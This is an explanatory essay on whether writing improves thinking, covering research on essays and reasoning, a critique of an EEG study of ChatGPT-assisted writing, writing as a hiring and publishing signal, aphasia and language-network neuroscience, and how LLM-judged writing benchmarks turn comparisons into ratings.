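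Bryan Goodwin looked at research on whether writing improves thinking in *Teach Critical Thinking to Teach Writing*, a 2014 article in the magazine of ASCD, an American association for educators. He found only a few studies. In one from 1987, Judith Langer and Arthur Applebee recorded students thinking aloud as they worked on social studies texts. When students answered study questions, they mostly recognised and recalled scattered facts. When they took notes, they attended to larger ideas but still didn't interpret them for themselves. They started to form hypotheses and evaluate ideas only when they wrote an analytical essay. The study was small and recorded only what students did during the task, so it doesn't show that their reasoning improved afterwards.

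*Learning to Improve* (Quitadamo and Kurtz, 2007) tested the reasoning of 310 college biology students at the start and end of the study, using the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Each week, some students wrote an analytical essay and the others took a quiz on what they had learned. ASCD reports that in one academic quarter the essay writers rose from the 45th percentile to the 53rd on average, while the others slipped from the 42nd to the 40th. On a normal distribution, the difference between those changes is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is close to the average effect on school subjects.

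Quitadamo and Kurtz found that the writers improved significantly at analysis and inference, but not at evaluation, the skill of judging how good an argument is. The students' instructor also affected the results. Students who already reasoned well benefited most from the essays. Goodwin compares this to the "Matthew effect" in reading, in which children who start with better skills also improve faster.

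One explanation is that an analytical essay gives people practice in reasoning but doesn't teach them how to do it. Students who can already spot an unsupported conclusion get weekly practice at it, but those who can't may repeat the same mistakes all term. Goodwin concludes that teachers should teach logic directly, and that people become better writers by learning to think. The study doesn't quite show that, because none of its students took a logic course instead. It also compared essays with quizzes, which gave students practice in remembering rather than in building arguments, so a weekly debate might have raised the scores as much as the essays did.

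Goodwin also remembers that when he taught first-year students in a course called "Thinking and Writing", his faculty adviser warned him that B papers would give him the most trouble. Some were precise and grammatical but had little original thought, while some sloppy papers had more. The experiments neither confirm nor contradict him, because they test the writers afterwards and don't measure whether the better texts came from the better thinkers. A pupil could learn a great deal by writing a terrible page about photosynthesis, like Schneier's students with their policy memos.

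### Writing with and without AI

If writing improves thinking, people who have a chatbot write their essays should lose something that those who write for themselves keep.

The best-known attempt to measure whether writing improves thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. In a fourth session, 18 participants from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups returned and swapped conditions. The four sessions took place over four months.

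The participants wore scalp electrodes that recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) while they wrote. The researchers calculated how strongly the signals at different pairs of electrodes were related, a measure called connectivity. They reported that connectivity was strongest and most widespread in people who wrote without tools, weaker in search engine users, and weakest in ChatGPT users. ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting their own essays accurately and felt the least ownership of them. When they later wrote unaided, their connectivity in two frequency bands was still reduced. The researchers call the harm they attribute to using ChatGPT "cognitive debt".

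The study is a preprint. In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) welcome it as important but argue that its conclusions go beyond its data. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That standard is demanding, but even the customary 80% would take roughly 100 people, and with the study's 54 the chance is about even. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate its size. The idea of a lasting debt depends on the fourth session, which had only 18 people, divided between two directions of switching.

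The EEG results are hard to interpret for other reasons. The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose them, and Stanković and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers had corrected consistently for the number of tests. If there were no real effects, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still look significant at the usual threshold. The researchers also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few significant connections may still have had plenty of activity. In one frequency band, the critics say, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools.

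Even if the EEG was interpreted correctly, weaker connectivity could reflect less thinking or, as Stanković and colleagues suggest, shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. Pasting in a paragraph and checking it is a different task from composing one, so brain activity would probably differ between the two.

The quoting result is easier to understand and probably right, because people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences a program wrote for them. But reciting a sentence is a poor test of whether someone understood the argument. The researchers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but reported no results from that question. The search engine group's results are also a problem for the idea of debt. If relying on a tool weakens memory, people who used a search engine should have quoted their essays less accurately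 than people who used no tool, but there was no significant difference between them.

A difference in practice could explain the lasting effect more simply. In the fourth session, the people who switched from ChatGPT wrote an essay unaided for the first time in the study, on a topic they had already seen. The group without tools had already written unaided in three sessions. Stanković and colleagues point out that the researchers needed a control group that returned to a familiar topic with the same tool as before. Participants also said they were short of time, which may have made them rely on ChatGPT more. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers acknowledge that they tested only one chatbot and didn't separate brainstorming, drafting and revising, so the study can't show which part of writing people lose by handing it over.

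There is a much larger body of evidence on studying with AI available, but it concerns exercises more than essays. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, cites a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could most easily do for them. They also did worse on later questions about that material, which they answered under supervision and so couldn't copy. But the students weren't assigned to use or avoid ChatGPT, and other things in their schooling changed over the same decade. The result could also have nothing to do with writing, since people learn less when they practise less.

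A student who has a chatbot write a whole assignment loses all three ways of learning from writing that Reinhart describes. The model organises the ideas, the instructor sees the model's mistakes instead of the student's misunderstandings, and the comments are about a text the student didn't write. Reinhart doesn't claim to know what role writing should now have in teaching, but suggests that teachers may need entirely new activities to achieve the same goals.

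A better experiment would randomly assign several hundred people to write an argument themselves, edit a chatbot's draft of it, or talk it through with a partner, all for the same length of time. A month later, everyone would judge unfamiliar arguments without help. If the writers did better than the editors but no better than the talkers, the benefit would come from working out the argument in your own words, which people can do by talking as well as by writing.

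## What a person's writing shows about their ability

Teachers, employers and admissions officers read people's writing to judge how able they are. For this to work, able people must write better than everyone else, and the difference must be large enough to show in a single text. This can be true whether or not writing improves the writer.

### Writing and intelligence tests

Psychologists can check this by giving the same people writing tests and intelligence tests. Many interpret the results using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, which sorts mental abilities into three levels. The top level is the general factor, *g*. The second level consists of broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned, including vocabulary) and processing speed. The third level consists of narrow abilities, several under each broad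 one. *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling* recently described the model as having 17 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

In the model, reading and writing together form one broad ability, separate from fluid reasoning. Both abilities are related to *g*, so good writers will tend to reason well, but a person can be much better at one than the other. According to *Multidimensional Scaling of Cognitive Ability and Academic Achievement Scores*, fluid reasoning typically correlates with *g* more strongly than any other broad ability does. A reasoning test should therefore be better evidence of general ability than a writing test.

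Kaufman, Reynolds and colleagues (2012), in *Are cognitive g and academic achievement g one and the same g?*, analysed two American samples, one of 2,520 people aged 4 to 19 and the other of 4,969 aged 5 to 19. Everyone had taken a set of intelligence tests and a set of school tests in reading, mathematics and writing. They extracted a general factor from each set of tests, and the average correlation between the two factors was 0.83. The correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 across age groups and was generally higher in older ones.

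This correlation is very high, but it is weak evidence about essays because the school factor combines writing with reading and mathematics, and the writing tests included spelling. The researchers also removed measurement error statistically, which a person reading an essay can't do. General intelligence correlates less with grades than with standardised tests. *Beyond Individual Tests* reports that it explains more than half of the variation in standardised school test scores and more than a quarter of the variation in grades, which means correlations of at least 0.7 and 0.5.

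Studies of writing alone suggest that it depends heavily on knowledge. *The relative contributions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll cognitive abilities in explaining writing achievement* found that comprehension-knowledge had moderate to strong effects on basic writing skills and written expression at most ages between 7 and 18. *The Role of Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) Cognitive Abilities in Predicting Writing Achievement* (Cormier, Bulut and colleagues, 2016) found that processing speed and fluid reasoning were also important. A pupil who writes a good page about volcanoes may reason well, or may just have a large vocabulary and know a lot about volcanoes.

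The correlation between scores on a single piece of writing and a single reasoning test can be quite low. *Modeling the relationships between cognitive-linguistic skills and writing in Chinese* reports on 340 primary school pupils who took Raven's matrices, a test in which they choose the shape that completes a visual pattern. The pupils also wrote texts in three rounds of testing, and their writing scores had correlations of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.19 with their puzzle scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that the better writer of two random pupils would also be better at the puzzles about 59% of the time.

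### Why a single essay is weak evidence

The pupils' writing scores didn't correlate strongly from one round to the next either (0.31 to 0.41), so a pupil who wrote one of the best texts in one round could easily be in the middle of the class in another. A score that varies this much can't have a high correlation with anything else.

Psychologists call this effect attenuation. It depends on each test's reliability, meaning how consistently the test ranks the same people, on a scale from 0 to 1. An essay score may be unreliable because the topic suited some people, because they were tired, or because a different grader would have given a different mark. If these errors are random, then:

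observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose the true correlation between writing ability and reasoning ability is 0.70. If an essay has a reliability of 0.60 and a reasoning test has a reliability of 0.90, the observed correlation will be 0.70 × √(0.60 × 0.90), or about 0.51. With perfect measurements, the better writer of two random people would also be the better reasoner 75% of the time. With these imperfect ones, the person with the higher essay score would have the higher reasoning score 67% of the time.

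Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. If the Chinese writing test had a reliability of 0.41, and we assume 0.90 for the puzzles, the correlation of 0.27 would become about 0.44. That estimate could be too high, because some pupils' writing probably improved more than others' between rounds, and the calculation treats that difference as error.

The correction is useful for studying how writing and reasoning are related, but an admissions officer with one essay from each applicant has to work with the observed correlation. Averaging the scores of four essays from each person in the example would raise the reliability of the writing score from 0.60 to about 0.86 and the observed correlation from 0.51 to about 0.61.

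More essays won't help if the graders consistently reward the wrong thing. If every grader prefers long essays, for example, their marks will agree and the scores will look reliable.

### What essay tests reward

Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at two American universities before he retired, argues that this happens in large admissions tests. These tests have often asked students to write for about half an hour on a general topic they haven't seen before. *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* combines findings from the College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance test, with other studies and data from Perelman's own students at MIT. He examined how much of the variation in scores was associated with essay length. The last column of the table converts his figures into correlations.

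| Time allowed | Variation in scores associated with length | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| No time limit, 1,250-word maximum | 1.7% | 0.13 |

Perelman argues that students who have to write immediately about something they have never considered can show little except how many words they can produce. He points out that no manager emails an employee asking for a well-organised response to "Failure is necessary for success" within 25 minutes.

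Length could also be a sign of ability, since a student with more to say will probably write more in 25 minutes. The figures come from different students doing different tasks, so time may not be the only reason they differ. Length also can't explain much of the variation in scores if word limits keep all the essays about the same length. Still, a high mark for a 25-minute essay is poor evidence that someone could work out a difficult argument over a week.

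Test designers chose this format partly to make scores more reliable. In the early twentieth century, the College Board gave students an hour and a choice of topics, but graders disagreed badly. After the Second World War, test designers got graders to agree by setting a single topic, providing a scoring guide and severely limiting the time. According to Perelman, these changes made scores more consistent but also more dependent on essay length.

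Computer grading has the same problem in a more extreme form. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scores essays for the GRE, a test for admission to postgraduate courses. Its score is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the number and length of paragraphs and the length and rarity of words. ETS chose the weights to match human graders' marks as closely as possible. Perelman compares these proxies to a library in someone's house, which suggests that the owner is well read, although anyone can buy books without reading them.

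Perelman and three undergraduates spent four weekly meetings building a program to show how badly the proxies could fail. It turns up to three keywords into an essay of meaningless sentences. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman describes submitting 38 of these essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. Sixteen received a 6, the highest possible score, including one about theatre that contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000.

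The experiment shows that an essay can get full marks from e-rater without containing any thought. These essays would probably have failed the real GRE, where a person also grades each essay and a second person grades it if the first disagrees with e-rater. The experiment also doesn't show that high scores usually go to nonsense. In one study that Perelman cites, the classroom version of e-rater predicted course grades accurately for every group of students except African Americans.

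In 2018, ETS researchers reported how to detect essays from Perelman's generator. He replied that nobody could use the generator in an exam, and that the real danger was students learning to write long essays full of rare words. ETS's own research gives some reason to worry about coaching. On one GRE essay, e-rater gave test-takers from mainland China scores 0.60 standard deviations higher than human graders did. The ETS researchers suggested that some of these students may have memorised long passages, which a person would recognise as slightly off topic but e-rater would score highly for grammar and structure. Graders that use modern language models are much more sophisticated, but they have their own biases.

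### Literacy without school

Good writers tend to do well on other tests, but even a perfect essay test wouldn't show why. People usually learn to write at school, where they also learn to take tests, classify things and explain their answers. Schooling could therefore improve scores on both kinds of test even if writing has no effect on general ability.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole's *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) describes an unusual opportunity to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. The Vai people of Liberia have their own script, which many of them learned from friends or relatives and used mainly for letters and records. Others learned English at school or Arabic to study the Qur'an, and many couldn't read at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who could write with people who couldn't, when neither group had been to school.

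*The Psychology of Literacy* found no general cognitive advantage from knowing the Vai script. People who had been to school did better on some tasks, especially when they had to explain their reasoning. People who knew the script did better on tasks that resembled how they used it. For example, they were better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, a skill that letter writers need.

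The people in the study were not randomly assigned to learn the script, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Writing letters is also different from writing essays, so the study can't rule out that years of arguing on paper would improve someone's reasoning. But it suggests that some of the abilities people associate with literacy come from school.

### Writing as a signal

Writing can be useful evidence of ability even if it has no effect on ability, as long as able people find it easier to write well. Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence argued in a 1973 paper that education could work this way, because employers can learn something from a qualification if able workers can get it more easily. The argument fails if everyone can produce the signal easily, and language models can now write a polished page in seconds.

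Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 300 think clearly about some matter. If 60% of them write clearly about it, and 10% of the others do, there will be 180 clear writers who think clearly and 70 who don't, so 72% of the clear writers will be clear thinkers. Now suppose that everyone gets help from AI, and the two rates rise to 95% and 90%. There will be 285 clear writers who think clearly and 630 who don't, so only 31% of the clear writers will be clear thinkers. A reader looking for a clear thinker would then do almost as well by picking people at random, since 30% of the whole group think clearly.

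The result depends on who benefits from the help. The table adds two other possibilities, and all its numbers are invented.

| Situation | Clear thinkers who write clearly | Others who write clearly | Clear writers who think clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| AI helps almost everyone | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| AI helps mainly clear thinkers | 95% | 12% | 77% |
| Others use AI more | 80% | 95% | 27% |

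The economist Bo Cowgill says in the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make skill easier or harder to recognise, depending on conditions. Skill becomes easier to recognise if people need to understand a subject before AI can help them write clearly about it, and harder if AI can write a clear page for anyone.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for short jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant offered a price, usually after spending less than two minutes reading the job description and writing a short proposal.

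The researchers used a language model to score the proposals on nine criteria. Five were about whether the worker had tailored the proposal to the job, and four were about general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, and workers got no credit for it if they had pasted in an old proposal. The highest possible score was 18.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67. By the last four months of the data, this had fallen to $14.85. Employers had good reason to care less about proposals. Among workers hired before ChatGPT, those whose proposals scored three points higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the score didn't predict this at all.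 The later sample was smaller (1,659 hired workers, compared with 8,185), but large enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the earlier one.

The reason seems to be that proposals stopped showing how much effort workers had put in. In both periods, workers who spent longer on an application were more likely to do the job well. Before ChatGPT, they also wrote better proposals. In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals automatically, and employers can't see who has used it. Proposals written with the tool had an average score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the tool, those that workers spent longer on scored lower.

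The study is stronger evidence about effort than about good prose. When Galdin and Silbert separated the criteria, they found that before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for tailoring, but found no clear sign of this for the general qualities, including clear English. A tailored proposal mostly showed that someone had read the job description carefully, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of how well they think.

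The before-and-after comparison also can't isolate AI's effect on writing, because the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 and the researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT outside the website. To estimate the effect of losing the signal alone, they built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed written proposals from it. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight.

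Randomised experiments can avoid some of these problems. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments on cover letters, in which AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

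### Scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar change in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers put online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To work out which authors had used AI, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They then looked for the same patterns in later abstracts.

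They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they did. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2024, including papers that the conference had rejected.

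In the invented example, AI could make clear writing almost useless as evidence, but a reversal would need something more, such as weaker researchers relying on AI more heavily (the last row of the table). The researchers' method of detecting AI may also have contributed. They acknowledge that it almost certainly misses authors who edited AI's text heavily, so the papers it found probably include a large share of careless ones. Reviewers may also have recognised AI's style and marked papers down for it. The study is observational and can't separate these explanations, so the researchers go too far when they say it confirms that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science.

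Complex writing isn't the same as clear writing, either. Orwell would have expected long words and sentences to be a bad sign, but before AI, papers that used them tended to be more successful, perhaps partly because difficult research needs technical words. The study shows that a feature of prose can stop being associated with better papers, but it doesn't test whether clear papers contain clearer thinking.

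Before AI, a paper's prose also gave some indication of where its author came from. After researchers started using AI, they posted more papers than similar researchers who didn't use it. The increase was largest for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the archive. For people with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was 24% to 46%. This is what you would expect if having to write in English had held back many good researchers, like the one Fourie describes. AI reduces that disadvantage, but Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer rely on prose may pay more attention to authors' reputations and universities.

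## Brain studies of language and reasoning

Good writers might tend to reason well because people reason in language, or because language and reasoning are separate abilities that usually develop together. Brain injuries can help distinguish these explanations, because a stroke sometimes destroys a person's language but spares much of the rest of the brain. If people reason in language, someone who loses it should also lose the ability to reason.

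### Reasoning after losing language

Most people with aphasia keep some language and might still be thinking in it, so the most informative patients are the rare ones who have lost nearly all their grammar. Rosemary Varley, a neuroscientist at University College London, has tested several of them.

*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) reports on three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. They could still match most single words to pictures. But they had trouble with sentences. They heard or read 100 sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between two pictures for each. They got only 32 to 49 right, when guessing would give about 50.

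In arithmetic, as in grammar, order and grouping change the result, but the men could handle both in sums. Each man got between 35 and 40 right on a set of 40 subtractions that included pairs such as 90 − 60 and 60 − 90. Each also got between 43 and 52 right on a set of 64 sums such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), which equals 6 but comes to 24 if someone ignores the brackets. Only 7 of their 52 mistakes on these sums came from working left to right.

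Their arithmetic wasn't perfect. S.O., a former professor with advanced mathematical training, got 11 of 20 division problems right. But the men probably weren't doing the arithmetic in words, because S.A. and S.O. had trouble with number words. When S.A. heard a number between 20 and 100 and had to find the written word for it, he was right 29% of the time.

Varley and the psychologist Michael Siegal had already tested how S.A., a retired police officer, reasoned about causes. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes one test in which S.A. saw a picture, such as a car that had hit a tree, and pointed to the likely cause. The choices for the car were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. On a test of arranging pictures into a sensible story, he scored at the 84th percentile. Another patient, M.R., scored at the 64th on similar tests.

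The researchers also tested whether patients understood that other people can be wrong. They showed S.A. a pillbox full of buttons and asked what someone else would think was inside, using cards to distinguish "think" from "really". S.A. made some mistakes but did much better than chance, and M.R. got all five of his questions right. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2006) describes a third patient, P.H., who was almost perfect at such tasks but had trouble with sentences like "She thinks that the box contains pills", a structure that some psychologists believe helps children learn to understand false beliefs.

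Logic is a harder case for the view that language and reasoning are separate, because logical arguments look so much like sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested S.A. again at the age of 78, along with a 50-year-old man, G.S., in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. The men had to find the rule that changed one list of digits into another, such as reversing the list. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from 40 people without brain damage. Michalowski's *Separating logic and language* reports that they could also convey the rules through gestures or sketches. On a test in which they chose the missing piece of a visual pattern, S.A. did better than about 99% of people his age and G.S. better than about 96%.

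S.A. took part in the studies of arithmetic, causes, false beliefs and logic, so much of this evidence comes from one man. Kean and colleagues reply that patients with milder impairments would be less informative, because they could be reasoning with the language they have left. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason without grammar, but a handful of patients can't show how most people reason when their language is intact.

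### Brain scans during reasoning

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates activity across the brain from changes in blood oxygen, so researchers can use it to study healthy people. Varley and colleagues note that many early studies found activity in language regions during calculation. But areas with different functions can be close together, and their positions vary from person to person. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko therefore locates the language network separately in each participant by comparing brain activity during the reading of sentences and made-up words. She then measures activity in the same areas during other tasks.

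*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews such evidence and concludes that the language network is largely inactive when people do mathematics, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what others believe. These tasks activate other parts of the brain.

Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, and at least 17 of them did each logic task. The table shows how much more active the language network was in the first condition of each comparison than in the second, as a percentage change in the fMRI signal.

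| Comparison | Extra activity in the language network | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences or made-up words | 1.55 | Yes |
| Finding a rule or applying a known one | 0.26 | Yes |
| Hard or easy logical arguments | −0.04 | No |
| Hard or easy visual patterns | 0.15 | No |

Finding a rule produced about a sixth as much extra activity as sentences did. The language network responded strongly to logical arguments, since participants had to read them, but no more strongly to hard arguments than to easy ones. An easy argument might be "If a box is heavy, it isn't empty. This box is heavy, so it isn't empty." A hard one might be "If a box is heavy, it isn't empty. This box is empty, so it isn't heavy."

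If people drew conclusions by manipulating sentences, you would expect the language network to be more active when the conclusions were harder. But comparing hard and easy arguments would miss any use of language that both require equally. The results from the patients can't settle this, because they couldn't read the arguments and took only the pattern test, which requires guessing a rule as well as deduction. Kean and colleagues agree that researchers still need a test of pure deduction without words.

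The scans also suggest that reasoning isn't a single ability. Finding rules and solving patterns engaged the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Harder logical arguments activated other frontal and parietal areas instead.

The language network is not silent during at least one kind of nonverbal thinking. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the network responds when people make sense of events without words, although they can do this without it. Some neuroscientists also object to the idea of a compact language network. In a letter, Drijvers, Small and Skipper argue that language is spread widely across the brain, and that researchers would see this if they used more natural language and relied less on averaging and on subtracting one condition from another. Fedorenko and two colleagues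 published a reply in 2025. If the critics are right, low activity in the language network doesn't show that language plays no part in a task, though S.A.'s test scores would be just as hard to explain.

### Fluent language with impaired reasoning

Fedorenko and colleagues also discuss people whose language is better than their reasoning. They say that people with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome, genetic conditions that cause intellectual disability, have close to typical language. Down syndrome is a doubtful example, since many people with it have considerable trouble with grammar. The researchers also cite schizophrenia, which can disrupt reasoning without destroying language, and people with brain injuries who struggle to solve problems but speak normally.

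Together with the aphasia cases, these form a double dissociation, in which each ability can fail while the other survives. This rules out a simpler explanation of the aphasia results, that reasoning survives more damage because it is easier than language.

These cases matter for judging a writer because they show that a person can produce fluent sentences despite serious difficulty with reasoning. But the researchers use "intact language" to mean that people can still process word meanings and sentence structure, and someone who can do both may still be unable to write a coherent essay.

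### Development and inner speech

All of Varley's patients had used language for decades before they lost it. S.A., for example, became ill at 45, so language could have helped build his reasoning in childhood and then become unnecessary. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes this objection, and adds that language may influence many kinds of thought that researchers don't test in people with aphasia. Varley and Siegal accepted that grammar might be vital to setting up reasoning.

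Fedorenko and colleagues reply that some deaf children whose hearing parents don't know sign language have little or no language for years, yet can learn mathematics and reason about causes. Brain scans also show that language and reasoning already use separate areas in young children. But some of the deaf children's reasoning develops late, so language probably helps, if only because children learn so much about the world through it. Kean and colleagues leave open whether a child needs language to learn to reason logically. The aphasia cases therefore don't show whether years of reading and writing improve someone's reasoning.

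Many people feel that they think in words. The linguist Noam Chomsky and some other researchers reject the view that language is mainly for communication (The New York Times, 2024). Watumull argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts, mainly so that we can communicate with ourselves. Some experimental evidence supports a role for inner speech, since people can do worse at a nonverbal task while repeating syllables or doing another verbal task.

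Kean and colleagues aren't convinced by these experiments. Any second task is distracting, so researchers need to compare the verbal task with an equally difficult one that has no words, and many haven't done this. Also, repeating syllables mainly engages the brain areas that control speech, which are separate from the ones that handle meaning and grammar. However, Kean and colleagues admit that people might use language too briefly for fMRI to detect.

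*Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (Hino, Umejima and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view, that linguistic factors are critical to conscious thinking. The team scanned native users of Japanese Sign Language as they solved picture quizzes and watched signed stories, looking for brain activity common to both. But they count recursion, the nesting of one structure inside another, as a linguistic factor. By that standard, sums with nested brackets are linguistic too, and S.A. could do them even though he couldn't understand "The man killed the lion".

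Other critics point out that people with worse aphasia often do worse on reasoning tests. Kean and colleagues answer that language areas are close to areas that support other abilities, so a large stroke is likely to damage both. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a study of a disease that gradually destroys language, gives this some support. The 14 people with the disease did worse than 28 healthy people on number tasks, particularly calculation. The gap in their overall scores remained after the researchers took language ability into account, so losing language doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

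Kean and colleagues accept that words can still help people think by letting them keep track of intermediate results, as digits and diagrams do. Varley's patients used pencil and paper for this purpose, which fits Menary's view that writing can be part of thinking, even when people aren't writing sentences.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction between formal and functional competence on this research. They associate formal competence, the command of a language's rules, with the language network. Functional competence also depends on abilities that other parts of the brain support.

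A tenant writing to her landlord about an overdue deposit needs formal competence to write grammatical sentences. For the letter to work, she also has to calculate how late the payment is, know what her lease says and guess what tone will get a reply. S.A. kept much of the reasoning such a letter requires but could no longer put it into words.

Mahowald and colleagues thought that the language models of the time had achieved unprecedented formal competence just by learning to predict words. They found functional competence less consistent and said that it often depended on more than word prediction.

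Their verdict on functional competence is now out of date, because developers have since introduced reasoning models. Kean and colleagues (2026) say that language models have had impressive successes on some tests of mathematics, logic and abstract puzzles, but that many researchers have found this reasoning unreliable and slow to generalise. They first submitted the paper in July 2025, so much of the work they cite is probably about models that developers have since replaced.

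The distinction is still useful, because a model can improve at one kind of competence without improving equally at the other. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) investigates whether the two are separate inside a model. It discusses a suggestion that models might use language more effectively if the two were as distinct in them as they are in the brain. Kean and colleagues say it is unknown whether the separation in people follows from the nature of the tasks or is an accident of evolution. If it is an accident, there is no reason to expect it in a language model.

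### Composing an argued text

No participant in these studies wrote an argument. A person in a scanner judges a three-sentence argument about coloured blocks. Writing an essay on free buses takes reasoning as well as language, because the writer has to decide which claims matter, notice where they conflict and work out what a reader will doubt.

Separate brain networks can still work closely together. Kean and colleagues say that the language network has to interact constantly with the systems for knowledge and reasoning, since people use language to share ideas. Even reading requires more than language processing in the narrow sense. Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that a reader has to build a rich mental model of the situation a text describes. A writer who can't work out what free buses would cost will probably write a poor argument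 about them, even if her grammar is good.

The aphasia cases show that language and reasoning are different things, but the two could still be strongly associated in ordinary writers. Similarly, tall people tend to be heavier, even though a person can lose weight without getting shorter.

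## How writing benchmarks produce a score

Expert readers are too slow and expensive to grade tens of thousands of machine-written texts, so writing benchmarks mostly use LLM judges. A model's score therefore depends on how the judge grades as well as on how the model writes.

### One story from prompt to score

In Lech Mazur's short fiction benchmark, every story must include ten assigned elements: a character, an object, a core concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. For example, a model might have to write a wry story about a retired beekeeper with a cracked compass who is trapped in a flooded library and wants to repay a debt, while also including the other five elements.

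In the original version of the benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Seven language models graded every story on 16 questions, and the writing model's score was its average rating from 0 to 10. That comes to 112 ratings per story and 56,000 per model, so an unlucky prompt or one harsh grader would make little difference to the score.

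The questions covered six literary qualities (character development, plot, atmosphere, craft, originality and cohesion) and how well the story used each of the ten elements, so most questions seem to have been about the elements. If every question counted equally, a story that scored 6 on each literary quality and 9 on each element would average 7.9. A story with those scores reversed would average 7.1, although most readers would probably prefer it.

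In later versions of the benchmark, language models compare two stories at a time instead of grading each out of ten, and software converts the results into a rating for each model tested. According to EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, one advantage of this method is that judges find it easier to compare two texts than to score one alone. You might hesitate between a 7 and an 8 for the beekeeper story but easily say that you liked it more than another one.

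### From comparisons to ratings

The usual way to convert comparisons into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor a rating and assumes that:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's rating − A's rating))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If A and B have the same rating, each has a 50% chance of winning. The software looks for the ratings that best fit all the results.

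Suppose model A's story beats model B's in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's rating is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If B beats model C in 60 of 100, B's rating is higher than C's by 0.41. A's rating is then 1.50 above C's, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

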